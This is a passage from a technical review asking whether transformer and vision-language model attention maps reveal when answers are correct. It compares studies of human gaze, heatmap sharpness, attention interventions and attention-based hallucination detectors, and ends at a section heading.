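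Neither result is easy to interpret. The researchers chose half of the plots because most of the older models failed on them and half because most succeeded, which tends to exaggerate a correlation. XLNet answered nearly all the questions correctly, which left little variation in accuracy to correlate with its attention. Comparing the kinds of model is more informative. XLNet was the most accurate, scoring 91% on the wider set of questions compared with 84% for the LSTMs, but its attention was significantly less like human gaze than theirs.

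*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's attention with how long 12 people looked at each word. The average weights in BERT's last layer had little or no correlation with those times. A measure that follows attention through all the layers correlated much more strongly, at around 0.6 for film reviews. Training BERT on the task the people were doing didn't bring its attention any closer to their gaze.

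A list of word frequencies matched people's gaze on the reviews better than the transformers did, because people look longer at rare words. Brandl and colleagues then gave a trained BERT the words of each text one at a time, in different orders, to see how soon it reached the right answer. Adding the rarest words first worked worse than a random order. A ranking of words can therefore closely resemble human gaze and still be a poor guide to which words help the model reach the right answer.

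Larger models don't necessarily match human gaze better. Christian and colleagues' best model matched gaze about as well as two general-purpose models with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Christian's team also cites a 2022 study which found that as image-recognition models became more accurate, the image regions that drove their decisions became less similar to the ones people use.

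### Tests that only models allow

Researchers can cue a person to attend to one side of a screen, but the cue may also change the person's expectations, and they can't repeat the same moment without the cue. With a model, they can run the same image and question twice, changing only the attention weights in a few heads, and read every vector before and after the change.

To test whether attention determines what a model describes, *Gaze Heads* redirected the model's gaze heads to another part of an image. The model's answer switched to that part 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. The same change to randomly chosen heads didn't redirect the answer. This is much stronger evidence that attention affects answers than any heatmap, because the researchers changed the attention themselves.

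But fewer than 9% of the heads have this effect, so a map averaged over all heads mostly reflects heads that don't. The experiment shows only that these heads select what the model describes. A model can describe the right part of an image incorrectly, just as radiologists can look straight at a nodule and dismiss it.

Changing a model's internal states can also mislead. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after each removal because the classifier would otherwise have received unusually small vectors, unlike those in its training. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected to weights that no trained network had produced. An intervention is most convincing when it changes the answer in the direction the researchers predicted and the same change elsewhere in the model doesn't, as in *Gaze Heads*.

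## Whether vision-language models answer correctly when they attend to the right place

The gaze-head experiments showed that attention can determine which part of an image a model describes. They didn't show whether attention differs between right and wrong answers. Mann and colleagues tested this with the VLM Reliability Probe, a set of measurements of what happens inside vision-language models as they answer questions, which they published in two papers in May and June 2026. The papers share models, data and most of their authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

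The three models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, each have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The main analysis used 3,090 questions. Of these, 1,000 came from POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, 2,000 were about counting and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended.

### Measuring how sharp an attention map is

Mann and colleagues calculated spatial entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier, from each layer's averaged attention. In an image with only four patches, a focused map might put 0.97 of the attention on one patch and 0.01 on each of the others, while an even map would put 0.25 on each:

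focused map: −(0.97 log 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 log 0.01) ≈ 0.17

even map: −4 × 0.25 log 0.25 ≈ 1.39

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of patches over which attention is effectively spread, here 1.2 and 4.

The second measure, the component count, is based on the number of separate hot spots. The researchers kept only the patches that made up the top 30% of the attention, grouped those that touched along an edge, and subtracted one from the number of groups, so a map with a single hot spot scores 0.

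Both measures had at most a tiny linear correlation with correctness, though they should be lower for right answers if sharp attention signals a trustworthy answer. The correlation was 0.001 for the component count (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). A classifier trained on 11 summary measures of attention and right-or-wrong labels was 52% to 55% accurate, which is close to guessing.

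The table shows how well different measures separated right from wrong answers on POPE, as AUROC.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probes for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL did extremely well on POPE but scored only between 0.72 and 0.85 on two other tests, one with general questions about photographs and one with questions about text in images. The probability of the answer, which requires no extra computation, did better than the probe in three of six comparisons. The two papers also report different results for the open-ended questions. For PaliGemma, one gives the probe a score of 0.834 and the other 0.738, which is the same as its score on POPE.

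Attention does contain some information about errors. Mann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict errors from the attention maps of all 32 layers of LLaVA, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. Unlike entropy, the complete maps record where the attention fell. The network had 18,432 inputs per question, and POPE has only 1,000 questions, so a larger training set might reveal more. But a person could not read this information off a heatmap, because the network had to combine attention weights from every layer.

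The gap between attention and hidden states also depends on how researchers read the hidden states. A linear probe of LLaVA's last hidden state scored 0.620, below the attention network's score.

### How attention can be necessary without signalling a right answer

Masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and PaliGemma's by 11.3. Masking any 30% of an image might remove something useful, so we'd need a comparison with randomly chosen patches to know how much of the loss came from hiding the most-attended ones. But the models evidently used information from the patches they attended to.

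This is compatible with a correlation of zero. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether a dog is wearing a collar, and its attention is concentrated on the dog every time. It gets 70 right. If we cover the dog, it gets only 50 right, the same as guessing, so it relied on information from that part of the image. But its attention maps look the same for the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones, so we can't use them to tell which answers to trust.

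In a real model, attention varies from question to question, but it may vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. The model may also settle on a right or wrong answer after its attention has settled. Mann and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into scores for possible next words. In LLaVA, attention sharpened at layer 2 and then hardly changed for about 28 layers, while the correct answer began to outscore the alternatives only around layer 21. Most of its lead came from the feed-forward steps, in which a transformer processes each token separately, rather than from attention.

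Mann and colleagues call this "symbolic detachment" and use it to explain why attention maps don't indicate reliability. On their account, a LLaVA heatmap mostly shows a selection the model made long before it settled on an answer. But this can't be the general explanation, because the sharpness of PaliGemma's attention was just as uninformative even though PaliGemma doesn't show the pattern.

### Sharp maps with wrong answers, and scattered maps with right ones

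In one example, PaliGemma received a photograph of a dog on a surfboard and the question "Is the dog wearing a collar?" The dog was wearing a red one, but the model answered no, even though its attention formed a single hot spot with an entropy of 0.321. The logit lens showed "yes" rising over the first ten layers and falling back by layer 14. The model gave its answer a probability of only 54.6%, so in this case the probability was a better warning of the error than the attention map.

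The entropy in this example is so low that attention was effectively on only 1.4 patches, far fewer than a dog usually covers. Mann and colleagues interpret the hot spot as attention to the dog, but an attention sink could also produce a map this concentrated, and entropy can't distinguish the two.

In another example, LLaVA had to count three baseball players. Its attention formed three separate hot spots, but it answered "four" with a probability of 92%. The probability was misleading here, but counting the hot spots would have given the right answer.

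Mann and colleagues also looked through 100 of LLaVA's wrong answers on POPE. In about 15% of these, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to a chair but answered no when asked whether there was one.

Conversely, about 22% of right answers came with scattered attention, which the researchers defined as an entropy above 4.5. Most of these answered questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" Grey light and wet surfaces may appear all over the picture, so spreading attention widely makes sense. POPE only asks about objects, so these questions must come from a broader set.

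### How mixing questions can hide a relation

If focus helps with some questions and hurts with others, the two effects can cancel out. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Type of question | Right with focused attention | Right with scattered attention |
|---|---|---|
| About one object | 45 of 50 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| About the whole scene | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Both together | 75 of 100 (75%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

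Focus has a correlation with correctness of about 0.35 for object questions and about -0.35 for scene questions. When we pool the questions, the correlation is exactly zero, although someone who knew the question type could still learn a lot from the attention map about whether the answer is correct.

Mann and colleagues give this as the reason for their near-zero correlation with entropy. It is plausible because about two thirds of the questions were about counting or spatial relations. A model should attend to several places to count three players or judge whether a cup is left of a plate, but the component count scores that as a lack of focus.

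But sharpness also failed on POPE alone, where every question asks whether an object is present. Pooling could still play a part there, because the model has a right place to attend to only when the object is in the picture. If asked about a chair in a room without one, a model that correctly answers no may have spread its attention over the whole room. Researchers would have to analyse questions about present and absent objects separately to find out.

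### Measuring where attention falls

Entropy and the component count don't measure where attention falls, so they test only part of the Attention-Confidence Assumption. They can also give good attention a poor score. LLaVA divides an image into 576 patches. If a dog fills 100 of them and all the attention is spread evenly over those 100, the entropy is 4.6, which Mann and colleagues would classify as scattered. Large objects are also easier to recognize, so a measure of sharpness may give poor scores to the maps for some easy questions.

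*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) also used POPE, whose photographs come with boxes drawn around the objects. It measured how much of the attention between image patches involved patches relevant to the question. The share averaged 13.1% for right answers and 4.2% for wrong ones.

This is the best evidence here that current kinds of models are more likely to answer correctly when they attend to the right place. But two averages don't show how much the groups overlap, so we can't tell how often the measure would identify a wrong answer. Object size may explain part of the difference, since large objects cover more patches and are easier to recognize. The analysis also concerns how image patches exchange information, whereas a typical heatmap shows attention from the question or answer to the image.

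### The AiR study of people and older models

An earlier study, *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), compared people and models on the same 1,422 questions. It recorded the eye movements of 20 people, who had three seconds to look at each picture. One question was "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?" To answer it, a person or model has to find the jeans, the girl and the bag.

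Chen and colleagues measured attention accuracy as the average attention inside existing boxes around the objects needed at each step of answering a question. On their scale, 0 is the average for the picture and 1 is one standard deviation above it. When a question asked for a property of an object, such as its colour, people who answered correctly scored 4.2 and those who answered incorrectly scored 2.0. The groups differed in where they looked, but both made about ten fixations per picture.

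Part of that difference may be an artefact. People answered 78% of the questions correctly, so the maps for wrong answers combine fixations from fewer people, which makes the maps patchier and tends to lower their score.

The models were of an older type that chose each answer from a fixed set. Some attended to objects that another program had already picked out, and others attended to the cells of a grid. The table shows how strongly attention accuracy correlated with performance across questions, for several of the steps the questions required.

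| Step | People | Model attending to objects | Model attending to grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare objects | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Name a property | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Check a property | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Relate objects to each other | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Find an object | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

For people, attending to the right place correlated modestly with better performance at every step in the table. For the model that used grid cells, which are closer to the patches in today's models, the correlation was positive at some steps and negative at others. This is evidence that the relation between attention and correctness can change sign from one kind of question to another, as the pooling explanation requires.

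Chen and colleagues also replaced the attention of one object-based model. Its accuracy rose by 8.0 percentage points with ideal attention, based on the boxes, and fell by 7.4 points with random attention, so where the model attended affected its answers. But the same model scored about 51% on a standard test with similar questions, so even with ideal attention it would probably have answered around four in ten questions wrong.

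The researchers found several reasons why correct attention and correct answers didn't always occur together. A model could guess that a bowl wasn't made of paper because paper bowls are rare. It could also attend to the wrong boys and still answer correctly, because they weren't wearing glasses either. Other models answered incorrectly despite attending to relevant parts of the image. One attended to people with a bag but missed the van that the question was also about, and others attended to a policeman but couldn't recognize him as one.

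These results may not carry over to current models. In the older design, the model computed its answer from a summary of the image, and attention determined how much each object or cell contributed to that summary. If an object got little weight, hardly any information about it reached the answer. A transformer has many layers and heads, so information can reach the answer by other routes.

### Attending to the evidence and still answering wrongly

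Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied current models using questions for which people had marked the evidence in the image. Many of these questions are about text, such as a line on a receipt. The early layers attended mainly to the words of the question. Deeper layers attended more to the image, and much more to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong.

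Some of the wrong answers were not misreadings. Sometimes the model declined to answer although the evidence was visible. The instructions allowed it to decline if the image contained no relevant evidence. Other answers were partly right. The model also made something up when it connected the brand name "logitech" with the words "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

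The finding shows that models can answer wrongly even when they attend to the right place, but it doesn't rule out a relation between attention and correctness. Liu and colleagues mainly compare how much attention the evidence and the rest of the image receive when the answer is wrong. The evidence could, for example, receive five times as much attention as the rest before a wrong answer and eight times as much before a right one. The amount of attention would then still help predict whether the answer is right. The result is therefore compatible with the higher share of attention for right answers on POPE.

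Liu and colleagues suggest two causes. The language part of these models is much larger than the part that processes images, so habits learned from text may override what is in the picture. Models may also not make full use of an image with a lot of irrelevant detail, just as language models sometimes ignore facts in a long document. Liu and colleagues didn't test the two explanations against each other, but they found that highlighting the attended evidence in the image improved answers.

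Attending to the right place isn't enough to answer some questions. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) gave models visual puzzles that required imagining folding paper or rotating a shape. People solved 80% of the puzzles and the best models fewer than half. Its attention analysis found that models could locate the relevant answer regions but couldn't reason reliably about them. This makes sense, because the folded paper isn't in the image. But *Mind's Eye* also lists misdirected attention among the causes of errors.

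### When prior knowledge overrides the picture

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' habits override what an image shows. They altered pictures of familiar things, adding a fifth leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked models to count. The five models, all from 2025 and including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, correctly answered every question about the original pictures but only 17% of the questions about the altered ones. For animals with an extra leg, the figure was 2%.

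About 76% of answers for the altered pictures matched the familiar version, such as four legs for the puma. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38% when the researchers removed or changed the background. The models could therefore count more of these things correctly than they did with the original backgrounds, and something about the familiar setting encouraged the standard answer.

Vo and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the output of image encoders, and it was 95% accurate on the leg-counting images. The encoder output therefore contained the information about the legs, and the error arose later. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so this result must come from models that give researchers that access, and it only suggests what went wrong in Gemini and o3.

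The experiments didn't measure attention, so the results fit two explanations. A model might have attended to all five legs and answered "four" anyway, or it might have attended mainly to the puma's head and filled in the rest from memory. If the first is common, an attention map that covers all the legs wouldn't rule out a wrong count.

### Separating failures to see from failures to know

A model can also recognize what is in a picture but lack the information needed to answer a question about it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to distinguish recognition failures from missing knowledge in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one example, a model confirmed that an insect was a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but gave its origin as the east coast of North America.

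The researchers excluded questions that any of the models could answer with a blank image, then tested each remaining question in up to three steps:

1. They asked whether the picture showed the right subject, such as a pale tussock moth, and whether it showed three wrong ones. The model had to get all four answers right.
2. If it did, they checked its answer to the original question, such as where the insect came from.
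3. If that answer was wrong, they repeated the question with the subject's name in it.

A model that succeeds only at the third step has the fact but can't retrieve it from the picture. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognize the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognized it, but needed its name to answer | 13–21% | 14–21% |
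| Recognized it and failed even with its name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

In all four models, most errors came after the model had passed the recognition test. An attention map centred on the moth could at best show that the model had found the moth, which wasn't the main difficulty. The test may overstate recognition, because the wrong names were chosen at random from the same broad category, and a model could reject a random alternative without identifying the exact species. The questions also required knowledge that isn't in the picture, so the proportions would be different for a question such as whether a heart looks enlarged.

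The same researchers trained probes to predict whether a model that had recognized the subject would answer correctly. A probe trained on the hidden states of the last eight prompt tokens scored 0.63 on area under the precision-recall curve, and one trained on attention weights scored 0.51. Guessing would score 0.30. Adding attention weights to the hidden-state probe lowered its score to 0.55.

These attention weights were evidently informative, but they covered only attention from each of the last eight prompt tokens to the few tokens just before it. They didn't show where in the image the model had attended, so the result is better evidence that attention within the prompt can reveal something about errors than that an image heatmap can.

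### Individual heads, layers and larger models

Averaging over heads could also hide a useful signal, because few of them act as gaze heads. Mann and colleagues checked this by selecting the heads that contributed most directly to the answer. Attention from these heads explained at most 0.8% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but up to 8% for PaliGemma.

That 8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, similar to the correlations for people in the AiR study. It is the best result from several combinations of features, so it is probably too high. Still, it suggests that the near-zero correlation for averaged maps may not hold for every head in every model.

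The layer also matters. Liu and colleagues scored each layer's attention by its AUROC, the probability that a random patch of the marked evidence received more weight than a random patch elsewhere. This score measures how well the layer's attention finds the evidence, not whether the model answers correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Average of all layers | Best tenth of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.92 |
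| LLaVA-1.5 | 13 billion | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The best layers are about a third of the way through the larger LLaVA model but more than three quarters of the way through the larger Qwen model. An attention map from the middle layers could therefore show the evidence clearly in one model and poorly in another, even if both models had found it.

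Larger models weren't consistently better at attending to the evidence. The best layers of the larger Gemma model attended to it better than those of the smaller one, but size made almost no difference for LLaVA and Qwen. Liu and colleagues found that the larger models still answered many of these questions incorrectly. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, for example, matched the reference answer exactly 69% of the time.

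Mann and colleagues suggest that attention might be more closely tied to correctness in larger models, or in models with more training on human feedback, but they tested neither. Larger models don't necessarily rely more on the picture. When Vo, Dang and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, the larger ones tended to count altered pictures less accurately, and gave the familiar wrong answer about 1.26 times as often. Outside researchers can't compare attention with correctness in the largest commercial models, because the companies don't release the attention weights.

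## Attention features that predict errors in language models

Text-only language models provide the best evidence that attention contains information about errors. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their source text. Since 2024, researchers have built detectors that use attention weights to find such statements. Some of these detectors separate right answers from wrong ones far better than the sharpness of an image heatmap does.

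### Attention to the source and to the model's own words

A model that summarizes an article can attend both to the article and to the part of the summary it has already written. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that the balance between the two is related to whether the model makes something up. For each head and each new word, they calculated:

A(source) = weight on the source ÷ number of source tokens

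A(own) = weight on the answer so far ÷ number of answer tokens so far

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(own))

Suppose the article has 200 tokens and the summary has 20 so far. If a head puts 0.60 of its weight on the article and 0.40 on the summary, the average weight per token is 0.003 for the article and 0.02 for the summary, so the ratio is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.02) = 0.13. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

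| Weight on article | Weight on summary | Summary tokens so far | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.43 |

The first and last rows have the same split of attention, but the ratio more than triples because the summary is longer. A detector that uses the ratio therefore also receives some information about how far into the answer a word comes, which could help it if errors are more common early or late.

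The main model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, has 1,024 heads, so each word gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a passage and trained a logistic regression on the averages. This simple classifier gives each average a fixed positive or negative weight. The training data came from 1,000 news summaries the model wrote and 2,655 questions it answered about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and its labels agreed with human judgements 97% of the time in a check of 70 summaries.

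The table compares the AUROC of the detector with that of a hidden-state probe on layer 28, averaged over the two tasks. "New task" means the researchers trained a detector on summaries and tested it on questions, or the reverse.

| Test | Lookback Lens | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, same task | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Marked passages, new task | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Eight-token chunks, same task | 0.86 | 0.96 |
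| Eight-token chunks, new task | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Detection is easier with marked passages because someone has already separated the supported text from the unsupported text. In practice, a detector has to scan the answer in chunks. In that setting, Lookback Lens was clearly worse than the probe on a familiar task and better on a new one, though its score on the new task was a modest 0.66.

Chuang and colleagues had the model write eight candidate continuations at a time and kept the one the detector scored best. This raised the share of correct summaries on another news dataset from 49% to 59%. Using hidden-state probes in the same way brought no improvement.

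The method also needs earlier text for the model to attend to. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) tested it on five classification datasets with single-token answers, and it did worse than the model's highest output probability on all of them.

### Heads whose attention drops at a wrong word

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, looked for a signal that doesn't require labelled errors. In one example, they asked Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model said a falcon. One attention head in layer 29 put a lot of weight on the preceding token until "falcon", where that weight dropped sharply.

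Most heads show no such pattern, and averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid it. The researchers' method, RAUQ, therefore selects one head per layer, the one that puts the most weight on the preceding token on average over the answer. It then calculates a confidence *c* for each token from the token's probability *p*, the selected head's weight *a* on the preceding token, and the confidence in that preceding token:

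first token: c₁ = p₁

later tokens: cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)aᵢcᵢ₋₁

uncertainty of the answer: −(log c₁ + … + log cₙ) / n

The constant α sets how much the token's own probability counts, and for most models it is 0.2. If a token has a probability of 0.9, the confidence in the previous token was 0.7, and the attention weight is 0.8, the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.63. With an attention weight of 0.2, the confidence falls to 0.29, although the token's probability is the same. RAUQ repeats this for each layer in the middle third of the model and keeps the highest uncertainty.

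Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They discarded up to half of the answers, starting with those RAUQ marked as most uncertain, and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. The resulting score, called the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 when the method does no better than discarding at random and 1 when it discards answers in the best possible order. Perplexity here means ranking answers by the average log probability of their tokens.

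| Model | RAUQ | Perplexity | Best method using repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.413 | 0.370 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.422 | 0.385 | 0.338 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.291 |

RAUQ had the best average for all four models. It added less than 1% to the running time, while repeated sampling made answers take at least five times as long. But sampling was better for some short answers. On trivia questions with Llama, the best sampling method scored 0.583 and RAUQ scored 0.522. RAUQ's average AUROC was only slightly higher than perplexity's, 0.716 to 0.710.

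*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) describes SAUQ, a successor to RAUQ. SAUQ predicted errors better than RAUQ in summaries by Qwen2.5-7B, but worse in answers to questions. For the summaries, measures based only on probability did better than both methods.

### Sharpness and sinks as inputs to a classifier

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used almost the same measure of sharpness that failed in vision-language models, but calculated it for each head separately:

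divergence = log T − entropy of the head's weights

*T* is the number of tokens the head can attend to, so the divergence is zero when attention is even and grows as attention becomes more concentrated. Van Dijk averaged the divergence over the answer and trained a logistic regression on answers labelled right or wrong. For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that required combining several facts.

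The classifier scored 0.78 with Mistral-7B on the second kind of question. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, scored 0.70, and perplexity scored 0.55. A hidden-state probe scored slightly higher than the classifier on trivia (0.850 versus 0.835) and lower on a test of common misconceptions (0.823 versus 0.906), though that test had only 216 examples. Van Dijk took the scores for the other methods from other papers, so differences in the labels or questions may explain part of the gaps.

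Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compared seven attention-based detectors more carefully, using the same answers and labels for each. Their own detector, SinkProbe, gives each token a sink score, which is the average weight it receives from itself and all later tokens:

sᵢ = (aᵢ,ᵢ + aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + a_T,ᵢ) / (T − i)

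Here *aᵤ,ᵢ* is the weight from token *u* to token *i*, and *T* is the length of the whole text. SinkProbe keeps the few highest scores from each head, without recording which tokens they belong to, and feeds them to a logistic regression.

It came first in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by about 1%. With Mistral-Nemo on trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.866 for Lookback Lens. An attention score that used no labels reached only 0.659, so training on labels made much more difference than the choice of attention feature. The comparison didn't include token probability or hidden states.

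### New tasks and new models

Training with labels helps a detector on familiar data, but what it learns may not apply to other data. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained several detectors on Llama-3.1 8B's answers, taken either from the same dataset as the test or from all the other datasets. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classes one of these detectors, TAD, with RAUQ as a method that combines attention with token probability. The table gives average prediction rejection ratios over ten datasets. The perplexity figure is the average of its published scores on the same ten.

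| Detector | Input | Familiar dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | Attention and probability | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| RAUQ (no labels) | Attention and probability | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Perplexity (no labels) | Probability | 0.385 | 0.385 |

On new datasets, the model's output probabilities worked better than any of the trained detectors. Chuang and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance, probably because both of their tasks supplied a document that the answer should follow. The ten datasets here include trivia and arithmetic, where the model is given only a question.

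Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input under matched conditions, with five models and seven datasets. Simple classifiers trained on hidden states or attention features, including the lookback ratio, were hard to beat on data like their training data. Their lead shrank considerably on new datasets, where some features based on output probability held up better. Classifiers trained on hidden states therefore share this weakness with those trained on attention. A classifier may learn what errors look like in trivia answers, or which kinds of trivia question the model gets wrong, and these patterns do not necessarily apply to other tasks.

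Moving a detector to a new model is harder still, because heads with the same number can have different functions in different models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the correlation between the lookback ratios of same-numbered heads was 0.04.

Chuang and colleagues fitted a regression that translated the attention heads of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 into those of the 7-billion version, so that a detector trained on the smaller model could be used on the larger one. This detector scored 0.81 on the larger model's answers to questions, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained on the larger model itself. But the two models belong to the same family, and fitting the regression required running both on the same texts.

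LEMON avoids matching heads by using a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The table shows the average AUROC for three tasks based on source texts.

| Detector | AUROC on the new model |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |
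| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 0.571 |
| Token probability | 0.598 |
| LEMON with probability only | 0.645 |
| LEMON with attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON with both | 0.694 |

The probe was unlikely to do well in this test because hidden states differ between models in their length and in what their components mean. But LEMON's result is good evidence that several models share some signs of hallucination in their attention. LEMON also scored 0.68 on ten other models answering without a source text, compared with 0.54 for token probability.

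### Whether attention adds anything to output probability

LEMON's score rose from 0.645 to 0.694 when it received attention as well as probability, so attention contained information about errors that the probabilities didn't. RAUQ's results also suggest this, but less conclusively. For Llama-3.1 8B, combining probability with attention raised the average from 0.370 to 0.388 without carrying confidence over from token to token. Carrying confidence over as well raised it to 0.413, but carrying it over without using attention gave only 0.330.

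About half of RAUQ's total gain over perplexity came from one dataset of science questions, on which perplexity did unusually badly. The probability of the whole answer, which also ignores attention, scored 0.459 there, much closer to RAUQ's 0.506. The paper also reports two different RAUQ scores for the same model's summaries of CNN articles, 0.452 in one comparison and 0.157 in another, so small differences between averages don't mean much.

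The gain may not depend on attention weights specifically. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced them with scores based on gradients, RAUQ's average over seven datasets fell only from 0.444 to 0.440. RAUQ also gives attention less weight in models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use. For these models, it sets α to 0.9 and replaces each token's probability with a measure based on the entropy of all possible next tokens. It averaged 0.379 for two such models, compared with 0.365 for token entropy alone.

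The most direct test comes from Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*. They had small Qwen3 models read a source text and another model's answer, then trained classifiers on the small models' internal activity. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores for the largest of these models, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Probability | Probability and attention | Hidden states | Hidden states and attention |
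|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth QA | 0.433 | 0.546 | 0.557 | 0.594 |
| HaluBench | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.742 | 0.791 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.576 | 0.578 | 0.670 | 0.671 |

The classifiers received seven attention features when these were combined with probability, and 64 when they were combined with hidden states. Across four sizes of reader and three benchmarks, attention significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 cases and never significantly lowered it. It significantly improved on hidden states alone in only 4 cases. Volodichev and colleagues compressed the hidden states of a single layer to 64 numbers, so fuller hidden states might already contain some of what attention added.

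Some of the HaluBench answers had to be removed first, because a program that saw only the words of the answer, without the source, reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the original set. As in the reading experiments, a detector can score well by recognizing the kind of text that tends to be wrong.

The attention in this experiment also came from a model that read the answer after another model had written it. This attention can help show whether a source supports an answer, but it can't show where the model that wrote the answer attended while writing.

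### Why a person can't see these signals on a heatmap

A trained detector can give each attention head its own weight, positive or negative. Chuang and colleagues found that more attention to the source was associated with correct statements in some heads and with errors in others. They suggest that the second group keeps the answer consistent with what the model has already written. If two heads showed equal and opposite differences between right and wrong answers, a detector could use either one, but a map of their average attention would look the same for both kinds of answer.

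| | Weight on source, right answer | Weight on source, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing only the best heads wouldn't help much. When Chuang and colleagues trained a detector on questions and tested it on summaries, it scored 0.85 with all the heads but only 0.71 with the ten most important. Van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads from the trivia classifier, and its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. The information is spread over many heads, much as it was in the network Mann and colleagues trained on all the layers of an image model. In vision-language models, *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found no attention feature that pointed in the same direction across heads, models and tasks.

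The drop at "falcon" is an exception because a person shown the right head could see it, but it was a chosen example. When Vazhentsev and colleagues selected heads in the same way and used only their attention, without probabilities, the average prediction rejection ratio was 0.144, well below perplexity's 0.370. The drop was in attention to the preceding token, so it doesn't show whether the model attended to the right evidence.

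SinkProbe relies on attention sinks, which someone reading a heatmap would ignore. Binkowski and colleagues found that the highest sink score, which usually belongs to the marker at the start of the text, strongly signals hallucination on its own. Software that leaves out such markers to make a heatmap easier to read also removes that signal.

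## Whether changing where people or models look improves their answers

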